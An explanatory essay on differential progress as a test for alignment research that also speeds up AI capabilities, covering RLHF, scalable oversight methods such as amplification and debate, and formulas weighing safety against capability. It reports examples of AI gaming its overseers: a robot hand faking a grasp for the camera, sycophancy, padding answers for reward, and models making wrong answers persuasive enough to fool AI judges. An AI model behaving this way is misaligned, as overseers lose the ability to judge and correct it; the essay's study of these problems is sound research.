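# Differential progress as a test for alignment research that also advances AI capabilities

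## The decision and the ideas it rests on

Differential progress is a way of judging research by its effect on the order in which protective and dangerous technologies arrive. In AI safety, people use it to judge work that advances both. Suppose a funder receives a proposal for a tool that would help people check AI systems' work and catch more of their mistakes. The tool would also make the systems more useful, because developers can train away the mistakes they spot, and useful systems attract money and customers. The funder, or the researcher who wrote the proposal, has to decide whether the project makes a catastrophe less likely on balance.

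People in the field usually call the two directions alignment and capabilities. Capabilities are what an AI system can do across tasks, whether or not anyone wants it done. Alignment concerns the goals the system pursues. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes an early definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, under which a smarter-than-human system counts as aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A system can be very capable without being well aligned, or the reverse.

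Most of the worry concerns systems more capable than today's. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as an intelligent person, and "superintelligence" to mean one that does them far better. In a note published by the Foresight Institute as *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described existential risks as "ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed". AI could cause such an outcome if people misuse it or if a system takes control for itself. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out Bostrom's argument for the second possibility: a superintelligence would have the means to control the Earth's resources, high intelligence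 does not determine a system's goals, and almost any goal would give the system a reason to gather resources, including humans. If the argument is right, a method for keeping AI in check is much more valuable before such a system exists than after.

### Training AI on human judgement

The funder is considering a proposal to improve the training signal, meaning the labels, ratings or rewards from which a model in training learns how well it did. The overseer is the person who judges the model's work and so supplies this signal.

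The best-known way to turn an overseer's judgement into a signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and in a video game the score can serve as the reward. Tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no such score, and a rough formula encourages behaviour that scores well without achieving the goal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with comparisons, in three steps.

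1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The person may also call a tie or decline to compare them.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total reward R, and training adjusts the rewards until they fit the choices people made.
3. The main model trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.

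The second step rests on a simple formula for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

With equal rewards, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

The method is attractive because it needs little human time, since the reward model stands in for the person during most of the practice. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

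Language models go through the same process, with answers in place of clips. Annotators rank pairs of answers, a reward model is trained on the rankings, and the language model is trained against that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) also covers the main successors to this method. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the preference pairs without a reward model. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a set of written principles, which saves human labour but makes the results depend heavily on the quality of the principles.

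OpenAI presented RLHF in 2017 as the work of its safety team. The method then "powered significant capability advances" (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, 2026), including models that follow instructions. So the funder's problem is real, though people still dispute how much RLHF sped up AI overall.

RLHF requires less of the overseer than demonstration does, because a person who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. But OpenAI conceded at the outset that the method can do no better than the overseer's sense of what good behaviour looks like. In one of the team's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like grasping to the overseer, who rewarded it.

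In the 2017 method, the researchers allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten. Random errors average out over many comparisons. But the robot hand exploited a consistent error, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced that error in the reward model.

Such errors become harder to notice as tasks get harder. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), when a model knows more than its labelers, they mark down correct answers they cannot follow and mark up wrong answers that look convincing. Milder versions of these failures are already familiar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong, and padding, where a model lengthens its answers because long ones earn higher rewards. Even on tasks people can judge, developers seldom check how reliable the labels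 are. A review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* found that most major RLHF papers do not report how often their annotators agreed with one another.

Using another AI as the judge does not remove the difficulty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a model trained against an AI judge with no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more persuasive but no more accurate. These answers can also fool judges from other model families. Panels of different judges reduce some biases, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

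Scalable oversight is the search for ways around this problem, using methods that let overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. The robot hand is a simple example. OpenAI's team drew thick white lines into the scene so that the overseer could estimate depth, and this fixed the problem. The lines helped with safety, by making the overseer harder to fool, and with capability, by helping the robot learn to grasp things. It is hard to see how anyone could have had the first benefit without the second.

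### From bans to differential progress

The idea of judging technologies by their order of arrival is older than RLHF. Bostrom introduced "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing from the weakness of bans. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is nanobots that replicate themselves in the wild. He thought people could still influence the rate of development and perhaps the sequence, so they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In his examples, vaccines, sensors and diagnostics should come early and biological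 weapons as late as possible.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned this into a general principle. The wording in Betz singles out dangerous technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk". If existential risk is the measure, a technology may do a fair amount of ordinary harm and still matter little.

Two years before the book, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon found the term "technology" too narrow. They argued that a good outcome from AI also depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone builds the first such system, and a solution to a philosophical problem is not a technology in the usual sense. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, they wanted work on safety to "outpace our progress on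 the problems of AI capability". Their version matters most for oversight research, because understanding can then count as protective in its own right. The funder has to compare the two kinds of progress they distinguished.

Michael Aird quotes their definition in a post for Convergence Analysis, then drops the word "intellectual". His "differential progress" includes any lasting change that raises or lowers risk, such as the spread of democracy, if that does lower risk. "Progress" is a slightly unfortunate word here, since the term also covers changes for the worse. Aird also points out that a choice can count as differential progress and still be a bad idea, such as slowing down a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve people's lives.

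The academic treatment came last, when Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) wrote *Differential technology development*, to their knowledge the first article to set out the principle comprehensively. Their definition, as one of the co-authors repeats it in a later chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*), is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". The new element is the interaction between technologies. On this view, a technology is not inherently good or bad, because its value depends on what else exists when it arrives. According to the 2022 paper, the principle can be used only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. The paper describes both as "sometimes viable", a modest claim that is probably right.

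### When one project advances both sides

Almost all the examples so far involve a choice between two things, such as a vaccine and a pathogen, but the oversight tool is one thing with two effects. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish defensive technologies, substitutes and safety technologies. The tool is a safety technology, since it reduces the harm from another technology by modifying it. Sandberg gives the example of permissive action links, the locks that made nuclear weapons harder to misuse from the 1960s on. The oversight tool poses a problem that these locks don't, because a better training signal usually produces a better model, while a lock doesn't increase a bomb's yield.

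Bostrom wrote in 2002, "Developments that advance offense and defense equally are neutral from a security perspective". He made an exception for developments by countries "we identify as responsible", because these give such countries an edge over potential enemies. An AI company can easily claim the same exception for itself. Apart from the exception, his view suggests the rule that people now apply to single projects. If equal gains cancel out, a project is worth doing when the protective gain is larger. Formal versions of this test differ on what to count on each side of the comparison.

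Sorting effects as protective or dangerous is harder than the rule suggests. Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought this seemingly defensive technology would make an American first strike more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen has also heard well-informed people disagree about brain-computer interfaces, with some calling them obviously protective and others calling them obviously dangerous. Perhaps most strikingly, Bostrom's own 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies to *speed up*, because it could help manage other risks, particularly those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify it that way, and he wonders how much such classifications depend on what people are worried about at the time.

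The judgement is still possible. Sandberg thinks it is most reliable when a technology acts directly on the problem, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and hard to predict. Oversight research has features of both. Anyone could see what the white lines did for the robot hand. It is harder to predict what better-supervised models will do once millions of people use them, or how much money they will draw into building the next ones. The protective effect is thus often easier to see, and the person judging the project often wants to do it. Nielsen advises getting independent assessments from varied sources and repeating them, which seems the least a funder should do.

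### Whether anyone can change the order

A blunter objection is that nobody controls the direction of technology, so if something is feasible and useful, somebody will build it regardless of one funder's scruples. Bostrom discusses this objection in *Superintelligence*, in passages that the forum summary *Differential technological development* reproduces. He grants a version of its premise, the "technological completion conjecture", which is that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

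The history of bans gives the objection some support. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology is light and portable, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. The American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to transmit. Even so, Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly. He notes that people fit locks on their houses even though locks won't stop a determined burglar.

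But differential progress only requires changing the relative timing of technologies, not stopping any of them for good. Bostrom replies that it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and funding can affect all of these. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. This is speculation, but people have changed the timing of other technologies on purpose. Decades of support for solar power, while it was still too expensive to compete, helped bring down the price of panels, which falls by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped. Cryptographers are now building codes that can withstand quantum computers, before anyone has built a quantum computer that could break the present codes.

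Speeding up protection has a practical advantage over slowing down danger, because a ban needs nearly everyone's cooperation, while a protective project needs only one willing funder to start. But if a project that improves protection also advances capabilities, a single team can release that advance too, and no other team can undo it.

Bostrom notes that people raise the futility argument when someone proposes to cut a field's funding and almost never when someone proposes to increase it, though it applies equally to both. The funder of the oversight tool can be similarly inconsistent, dismissing the capability gain on the grounds that a competitor would have found it within the year while counting the safety gain in full. If the tool makes AI products better, competitors have a reason to build it too, so some of the safety gain would also have come without the funder's money.

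## Stating the test: what has to advance faster than what

A funder who accepts that protection should gain more than danger still has to decide what "more" means, because safety and capability have no common unit or agreed conversion rate. Some people in AI safety divide the safety a project gains by the capability it gains. Others subtract a penalty for the capability and check whether any safety is left. Still others track the understanding gap, the distance between what AI systems can do and what humans understand about them well enough to judge and correct. All three methods give the same result for a vaccine, but they can give different results for the oversight tool.

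Every version of the test assumes that people can tell safety from capability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, doubted this in a January 2023 interview. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* records him saying that "they're almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other. He has a point about ordinary mistakes, since a smarter model makes fewer of them. But the risk of a system taking control depends on how safe AI is when it becomes able to do so, and making a harmless model powerful sooner does not make AI safer at that point.

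### Safety per unit of capability

The best-known version of the test comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. By "general capabilities" they mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision making. They picture a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. The researcher might produce model B, which scores better on safety and is no more capable than A. Or the researcher might produce model C, which scores better on safety and is also more capable. They call the extra capability in model C a capabilities externality, and they think its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents and also do more damage. They want researchers to measure both effects and improve "a safety-capabilities ratio":

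ratio = safety gained / capability gained

The worked example is anomaly detection in image classifiers, which means detecting images unlike anything the model trained on. Classifiers that are better at naming everyday objects also tend to be better at this. A researcher can therefore raise the safety score by building a better classifier, but this makes the field no safer than it would have been by default. Some methods improve anomaly detection while leaving classification accuracy about the same, and only these count as differential progress.

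If we judge a method by the ratio of its alignment progress to its capabilities progress, we no longer need to argue over whether it counts as alignment or capabilities research. RLHF is obviously both. Its critics can say that its ratio is too low, because it did a great deal for the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a chatbot and much less for the kind that would restrain a superintelligence. Its defenders can dispute the numbers, which is more useful than disputing the label.

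It also encourages researchers to break a goal into parts, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do with truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by being right more often (accuracy), by being confident to the right degree (calibration) or by reporting what it represents internally (honesty). Accuracy is plainly a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. The funder could ask for a similar split. A tool that flags mistakes for a person to read probably has a smaller externality than the same tool built into the training process, although that person may well use the flags for training later.

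Research on human feedback does poorly on this version of the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns what users prefer across many tasks will become generally smarter. They recommend that safety researchers go beyond a good ratio and try to avoid general capabilities externalities altogether, because many other people are already advancing capabilities and many safety problems don't require advancing them.

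The ratio ignores the size of a project's effects. A project with no capabilities externality has an infinite ratio, however little safety it produces, so a researcher could get a perfect score by spending a career on nearly useless work.

### Subtracting the cost

Suppose the funder can pay for one of two projects, which need the same money and staff. The clean project yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. The mixed project yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability. The clean project wins easily on the ratio (infinity against 10), and it is the only one that satisfies the stricter advice. Yet many people would choose the mixed project, and some safety researchers argue for exactly that choice. They think the right quantity is a difference:

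net effect = safety gained − c × capability gained

Here c is the number of units of safety needed to offset one unit of capability. The clean project scores 1 whatever c is, and the mixed project scores 10 − c, so the mixed project is better whenever c is below 9. At 9 the two are equal, and above 10 the mixed project is worse than doing nothing.

The condition about money and staff matters. If the clean project needed a tenth as much of each, the funder could pay for ten like it and get 10 units of safety with no capability gain, which is better than the mixed project for any positive c.

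The net effect is above zero exactly when the ratio is above c. A funder with some idea of c can therefore use the ratio to judge whether a project is better than nothing, but not to choose between two acceptable projects. For example, if c is 5, a project with 3 units of safety and 0.1 of capability has a ratio of 30 and a net effect of 2.5, while a project with 20 and 2 has a ratio of 10 and a net effect of 10. The second project does four times as much good despite its lower ratio. Ranking by ratio would make sense if the field had a fixed allowance of capability and wanted the most safety for it, but nobody has set such an allowance.

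To estimate c, one could measure safety in hundredths of a percentage point off the chance of catastrophe, and capability in months by which dangerous AI arrives sooner. If a month's acceleration raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, c would be 5. These figures are invented, and any real estimate would be very uncertain. People who think, like Nate Soares, that crucial alignment research needs many years of sequential work will put c high, while people who think most useful safety work can only happen once powerful models exist will put it low. Much of the argument about "dual-use" alignment research is a disagreement about c, even though the people arguing say they disagree about the research.

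The result of the test can also depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or proportional terms. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed research on getting useful help from models that know more than the people supervising them, and considered whether it would do harm by attracting investment to AI. She estimated that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about 100 times what it spent on this kind of alignment work. An extra dollar for the alignment work would therefore have to attract about $100 of AI investment to speed up AI by the same proportion. She thought this was unlikely but possible.

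The calculation is sensible, but it treats 1% more AI investment as being as bad as 1% more alignment work is good. Someone who thought the extra investment was five times as bad would get a break-even point of $20. Cotra said she wasn't convinced that speeding up AI was bad on balance, but she still treated the risk from exciting demonstrations as a point against her proposal, largely in deference to people who were more worried.

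### Whether understanding has to keep pace

Capability and safety are both very broad, and for oversight research there is a narrower way to state the concern. The strict form of the argument runs like this:

1. The risk from AI grows with the understanding gap.
2. Better oversight makes AI systems more able as well as better understood.
3. So oversight research is worth doing only if human understanding keeps pace with what the systems can do.

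The first premise is plausible because an overseer can't correct output they can't judge. Cotra gave the example of asking GPT-3, a language model, for health advice. It had absorbed far more information about symptoms and remedies than a typical person on the internet has, but it tended to answer as such a person would. Trainers with less of this information would struggle to tell whether the model was giving the best advice it could. The worst outcome with GPT-3 was a bad tip about a rash, but the trainers' ignorance could be fatal if the system were running a laboratory.

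How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do as well as on how far understanding lags behind. People understood very little about GPT-3, but it was not going to take over the world. A person could also misuse a system that its developers understood perfectly.

The second premise holds for most oversight research, largely by design. Cotra wanted the models in her projects to be "genuinely useful", and said that if they weren't, the work probably didn't count. But she treated making models larger as a separate activity with its own risks.

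Defenders of the conclusion with the "only" in it are hard to find. Cotra's essay comes close in one place, where she hopes people will learn to use models' full abilities on hard-to-measure tasks at each stage of progress, so that they enter the next stage with the best possible assistants. But she offers this as a safer path and doesn't make it a condition for doing the research.

An earlier discussion concerns interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gave what he said was his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led interpretability research at OpenAI. In this account, Olah thought that interpretability research probably does speed up capabilities, and that the main question was whether people who understand networks can design better ones than automated search can.

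- If they can, capabilities advance faster. The field also shifts towards systems that people design on purpose and understand, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly.
- If they can't, the research doesn't speed things up. It loses that benefit too, but people can still use the tools to check a finished model for problems.

The main harm comes with a large benefit, and Olah was willing to bet that the benefit was bigger. He gave no numbers for this judgement about the net effect, and a reader who thinks acceleration is very harmful has no particular reason to agree with it.

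Olah also suggested that models might become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they improve. Very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones are hard because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts. Stronger models become clearer again up to about human level, after which he expected their concepts to become alien to us. If he is right, understanding may keep pace with capabilities for part of the way with less effort than people fear, then fall behind when it matters most. He based this on early image classifiers, so it was little more than a hypothesis.

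### Testing the word "only"

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. For example, suppose that without the oversight tool, AI systems would gain 10 units of ability over the next few years and humans would gain 2 units of understanding. If the funder pays for the tool, those gains become 12 and 6.

| | Ability gained | Understanding gained | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
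| Without the tool | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| With the tool | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Understanding doesn't keep pace with or without the tool, so under the strict argument the funder should refuse. But refusing makes the gap grow by 8 instead of 6. The strict argument wrongly holds the project responsible for 10 units of ability that other people would produce anyway. The tool itself adds 2 units of ability and 4 of understanding.

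"Keep pace" can also err in the other direction, by passing a project that makes things worse. Suppose that without another project, ability would rise by 2 and understanding by 6, and that with it they rise by 7 and 8. Understanding keeps pace in both cases, so the strict argument doesn't rule the project out. But the gap shrinks by only 1 with the project, and would have shrunk by 4 without it.

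A better conclusion is that oversight research is worth doing only if it leaves the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been. This condition is a version of the net effect. The tool narrows the gap by 4 − 2 = 2, which is the earlier formula with understanding in place of safety and c fixed at 1.

Setting c at 1 would be right if the gap were the only danger. But GPT-3 suggests that ability matters in its own right, and so does the argument that faster progress leaves everyone less time. A funder with those concerns might set c at 3, and the tool would then score 4 − 6 = −2. So the same project, with the same ratio of 2, fails "keep pace", passes the comparison of gaps, and fails again for a funder who gives ability more weight.

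The funder should also ask what else the money could fund. Suppose a rival project leaves ability at 10 and raises understanding to 5. It adds less understanding than the tool does, but the gap grows by only 5. On these figures the rival is better than the tool for any c above one half, even though the tool beats doing nothing when c is below 2.

I think most people on either side would grant that "keep pace" is still a useful test when the decision is about something larger than one project. A company deciding whether to train a much more powerful model controls a good part of the progress in ability, so it makes sense to ask whether its understanding is keeping up. The comparison with the world without the tool can also be too comforting. In the invented case, the funder made the right choice and the gap still grew by 6. Every project could pass that comparison while the field as a whole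 fell further behind.

### The X-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to reason this way in public, so they designed the X-risk sheet, a set of fifteen questions for authors to answer and attach to their papers.

The first eight concern how the work might make advanced AI safer. Authors explain which dangers the work reduces, directly or indirectly, and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Then they tick a box for each warning sign that applies, such as fragile results, heavy reliance on human supervision, or a loss of usefulness so large that competition will push developers to drop the method.

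The next six questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and then have to name a way in which it hastens capabilities or existential risk. They also tick boxes, including one for work on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study and another for work that helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency and "helpfulness". No single tick decides the balance. The last question is for anything else authors want to add.

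Oversight research is bound to tick boxes on Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist. One box is for reliance on human supervision, which oversight research needs. They justify that box with Gilb's law, the maxim that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. Oversight research also usually aims to make models more helpful, which ticks another box. A funder who only counted ticks would reject most of it.

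Two completed sheets show how differently the questions can be answered. One, in the same paper, is for *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text adventure games in which people labelled actions as morally good or bad. The games let researchers measure whether an AI player behaves well, separately from whether it wins. Since they overlap with games that researchers already used, they add little new material for training raw ability. In the sheet, the team criticises itself for modifying a popular software library to make GPT-2, an older language model, generate text faster, which "contributes to general capabilities research". The team still left the box for general goals empty, reasoning that other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

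The other sheet concerns human feedback, so it is closer to the funder's problem. RLHF usually treats all feedback as if it came from one person, although a team of annotators may include a nurse, a lawyer and a programmer. To allow for unreliable judgement, researchers often include a term, β, in the formula for the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(β × R(A)) / (e^(β × R(A)) + e^(β × R(B)))

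If β is 0, the person chooses between two clips at random. If one clip's reward is one point higher, the person picks it about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β vary with the clips as well as with the person, so that each teacher is reliable about some things and unreliable about others.

Researchers trained simulated agents on feedback from four artificial teachers with different specialities. When the system chose a teacher at random for each question, the average final reward was 396 on a pole-balancing task and 259 on a walking task. When it always chose the teacher who knew most about that question, the averages were 756 and 890. The pole-balancing scores varied a lot between runs, and the expertise of real annotators (β) isn't known in advance. Still, the result illustrates the dilemma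 on a small scale, because the same change gave the agents better supervision and made them much better at their tasks.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledged on their sheet that better reward models had already improved language models and might hasten existential risk, and that the technique could let more people train AI for antisocial purposes. They defended the work by arguing that AI is improving fastest at tasks where success is easy to measure, such as maximising clicks, and that better feedback would help it keep up on tasks where success is hard to measure, such as alignment research.

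This compares two kinds of *AI* ability, so it differs from "keep pace" even though it sounds similar. A system could become excellent at alignment research while the people relying on it understood it no better than before. The argument also needs the AI's research to reach humans in a form they can check.

They expected the work to be "net-positive" but said they were unsure, and they directed readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view. They also conceded that the details of their project would probably not change the minds of people who already held strong views on reward modelling. That seems to me to describe the whole debate, because the sheet shows the effects on each side, but the verdict depends on a value of c that the authors already held.

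### Researchers who approve their own work

When a test depends on estimates, the people who make them can easily pass it. The mixed project from earlier, with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, does harm if c is really 12. A researcher who puts c at 8 will report a net gain of 2, and nobody can show that 8 is wrong. The people filling in the sheets usually want the work to go ahead, and Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write *Jiminy Cricket*. They had a fair reason for leaving the box empty, which was that somebody else had already done it, but a less careful team would give the same reason.

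People can have this bias without being dishonest. Someone joins an AI company hoping to find a project with an excellent ratio, doesn't find one, and settles for one that is just good enough to describe favourably to friends. A few years of this could produce a large field of alignment research that mostly improves products.

The best argument for telling researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether relies on a distinction moral philosophers draw between what makes an act right and the procedure people should use to decide. A defender of the strict rule can agree that the net effect is what matters and still think that people under commercial pressure will do better by following a simple rule than by estimating the net effect themselves. Many doctors refuse to treat their own families for much the same reason.

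Under the rule, some convenient excuses for advancing capabilities also fail. One is that safety researchers must build stronger models to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already enough problems to study, and that researchers can wait for others to build the models. Another is that a team with pure motives should race ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that such a team could count on keeping its lead, and they think the money might reduce more risk if spent on safety research.

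But the rule gives up a lot if c is low. When c is 1, choosing the clean project over the mixed one means a net gain of 1 instead of 9. A method with no benefit for capabilities may also go unused. Another of the sheets in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* covers adversarial training, in which a model practises on inputs designed to fool it. The method made image classifiers harder to fool, but it also made them less accurate on normal images and more expensive to train. It looks ideal on the ratio, but most real-world image classifiers don't use it.

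The rule also requires judgement, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a general capability. If a method stops a chatbot from confidently stating falsehoods, one person will call this a gain in honesty that doesn't advance general capabilities, while another will say it removes one of the main obstacles to selling the chatbot. A researcher who wants to approve the project can choose the first description.

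Alternatively, the funder can keep the net effect as the test but leave less of the estimating to the researchers. The funder can ask them to write down their figures for safety, capability and c before they see any results, and can pay an outsider with no stake in the project to answer the question about how it might do harm. The funder can also demand a margin for error based on the ratio, which equals the value of c above which a project is worse than doing nothing. For the mixed project that value is 10, so a funder whose best guess is 3 could be too low by a factor of three and the project would still have a positive net effect. The invented oversight tool, with 4 units of understanding for 2 of ability, fails if c is above 2.

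## Telling the capability story of weak-signal amplification from the safety story

The invented oversight tool narrowed the gap because it added 4 units of understanding, a made-up number. In a real proposal, the estimate would depend on an account of how the method works. Most oversight research is weak-signal amplification, which turns limited or unreliable human judgement into a signal good enough to train a stronger model. The capability story is that this lets AI learn tasks nobody could train it on before, and the safety story is that it lets people find out what their AI systems are doing and correct it. Proposals tend to present the two together, as if the second followed from the first.

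### One question, split into parts

Suppose a company wants to know whether anyone broke into its network last night, and its only record is a 10,000-line log. A security worker can tell whether a single line looks suspicious, but she can't hold all 10,000 in her head. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), by Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, uses a larger version of this problem. Their method assumes that the overseer can do very small pieces of the task and can see how to divide larger ones.

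1. The overseer labels single lines as suspicious or not, and a model learns to do the same.
2. She takes a block of ten lines, asks the model about each and combines the ten answers into a verdict on the block. The model trains on these verdicts until it can judge a block directly, without splitting it.
3. She takes a block of 100 lines, splits it into ten blocks of ten, and combines the model's answers as before. The model trains on those verdicts too.
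4. Two more rounds take her to 1,000 lines and then to the whole log.

Without a model, she would have to answer 10,000 questions about lines and 1,111 about blocks. With a model, she never combines more than ten answers at a time, and at the end the model answers the original question in a single step.

A lot depends on how the overseer splits the question. An intruder might leave one harmless-looking line near the start of the log and another near the end, and if she only cuts the log into blocks, no block will contain both. In OpenAI's example, the overseer asks about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. An overseer who forgets the third question can get a confident "no" even though somebody broke in.

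Errors also build up. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a model that errs 1% of the time. If a task combines ten of its decisions and any one error spoils the result, the task fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). Combining ten such tasks in the same way raises the failure rate to 63%. One remedy is to take the majority answer from three copies of the model. If their errors were independent, the failure rate for one decision would drop from 1% to about 0.03%. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and voting can't correct those.

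### The same question as a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person with less knowledge than either model picks the winner. Training rewards each model for winning.

In the log example, one model, Alice, claims that somebody broke in, and the other, Bob, denies it. Alice says the evidence is somewhere in lines 2,001 to 3,000, then narrows it to a hundred lines, then to ten, and finally to line 2,417, where somebody changed a router's settings at 2:12 in the morning. Bob replies that this was the scheduled update. Alice points to line 1,030, which shows that the update had finished by one o'clock. Bob concedes, and the overseer has read only two of the log's 10,000 lines.

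Amplification covers every branch of the question, while debate follows only the branch in dispute. A log ten times as long would have ten times as many lines to check, but the debate would need only one more step. This shortcut depends on the debaters' incentives. If Alice had invented a break-in, Bob would have won by explaining whichever line she chose. The hope is that lies are generally harder to defend than to expose, so models trained to win will learn to tell the truth. Nobody has shown that this holds for every kind of question.

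### Judging with helpers, and learning from a worse judge

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed, also in 2018, keeps the ordinary RLHF loop but gives the overseer assistants. Suppose the company wants a model that writes a full report on the night's events. The overseer can't tell a good report from one that only looks good, so she starts with smaller jobs she can judge. She uses RLHF to train one assistant to find the log lines behind a claim and another to spot times that conflict. She then compares pairs of reports with their help, and the report-writing model trains on her choices. That model can then help her judge something harder, such as a plan to rebuild the network. She judges finished work here, rather than putting the answer together herself as she does in amplification.

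In weak-to-strong training, nobody helps the overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used a small model to stand in for the human. They trained it on correct labels, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on these labels, which contained mistakes. For comparison, they separately trained the larger model on correct labels.

A student can outperform its only teacher because a large model has already learned something like the concept of a break-in from its earlier training text, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. But the student could also learn to predict the teacher's labels, including the errors, since the training rewards exactly that. Random errors are hard to copy, but a consistent mistake like the one the robot hand exploited can be as easy to learn as the truth. To discourage copying, Burns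 and colleagues added a term to the training that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when it differs from the label. The students usually outperformed their teachers, though by much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

| Procedure | Source of the stronger signal | What the overseer has looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Answers to smaller questions | The parts, until the model learns to do without them |
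| Debate | An opponent who gains by exposing flaws | The point that decided the argument |
| Recursive reward modelling | Helpers that learned easier judgements first | Finished work and the helpers' findings |
| Weak-to-strong training | What the strong model already knows | Only the examples she labelled |

### Where the two stories part

The capability story starts from a fact about machine learning that OpenAI stated in 2018: "If we don't have a training signal we can't learn the task." Designing a city's transit system has no score, and no one person can judge the whole design, so AI can't learn to do it until somebody finds a way to supply a signal.

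The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* treats this story as a serious criticism. People often justify scalable oversight with the example of an AI chief executive whose decisions no human could properly evaluate. The post's author thinks nobody should try to build one. If AI should do only what people feel able to judge without AI help, then research on supervising anything more ambitious looks "mostly like capabilities research". One commenter argues, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika do, that safety researchers needn't develop what companies will pursue anyway.

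The safety story has more steps.

1. The model knows something about its own work that the overseer doesn't, such as a weakness it has left in some code.
2. The procedure brings this to the overseer in a form she can check.
3. She marks the work down.
4. Training makes such behaviour rarer.

Any accurate signal will produce steps 3 and 4, whether or not the person giving it understands the outputs. The capability story and the safety story differ at step 2. AI becomes more capable as long as the outputs get better, but the overseer can catch what the signal misses only if she knows why the good outputs are good.

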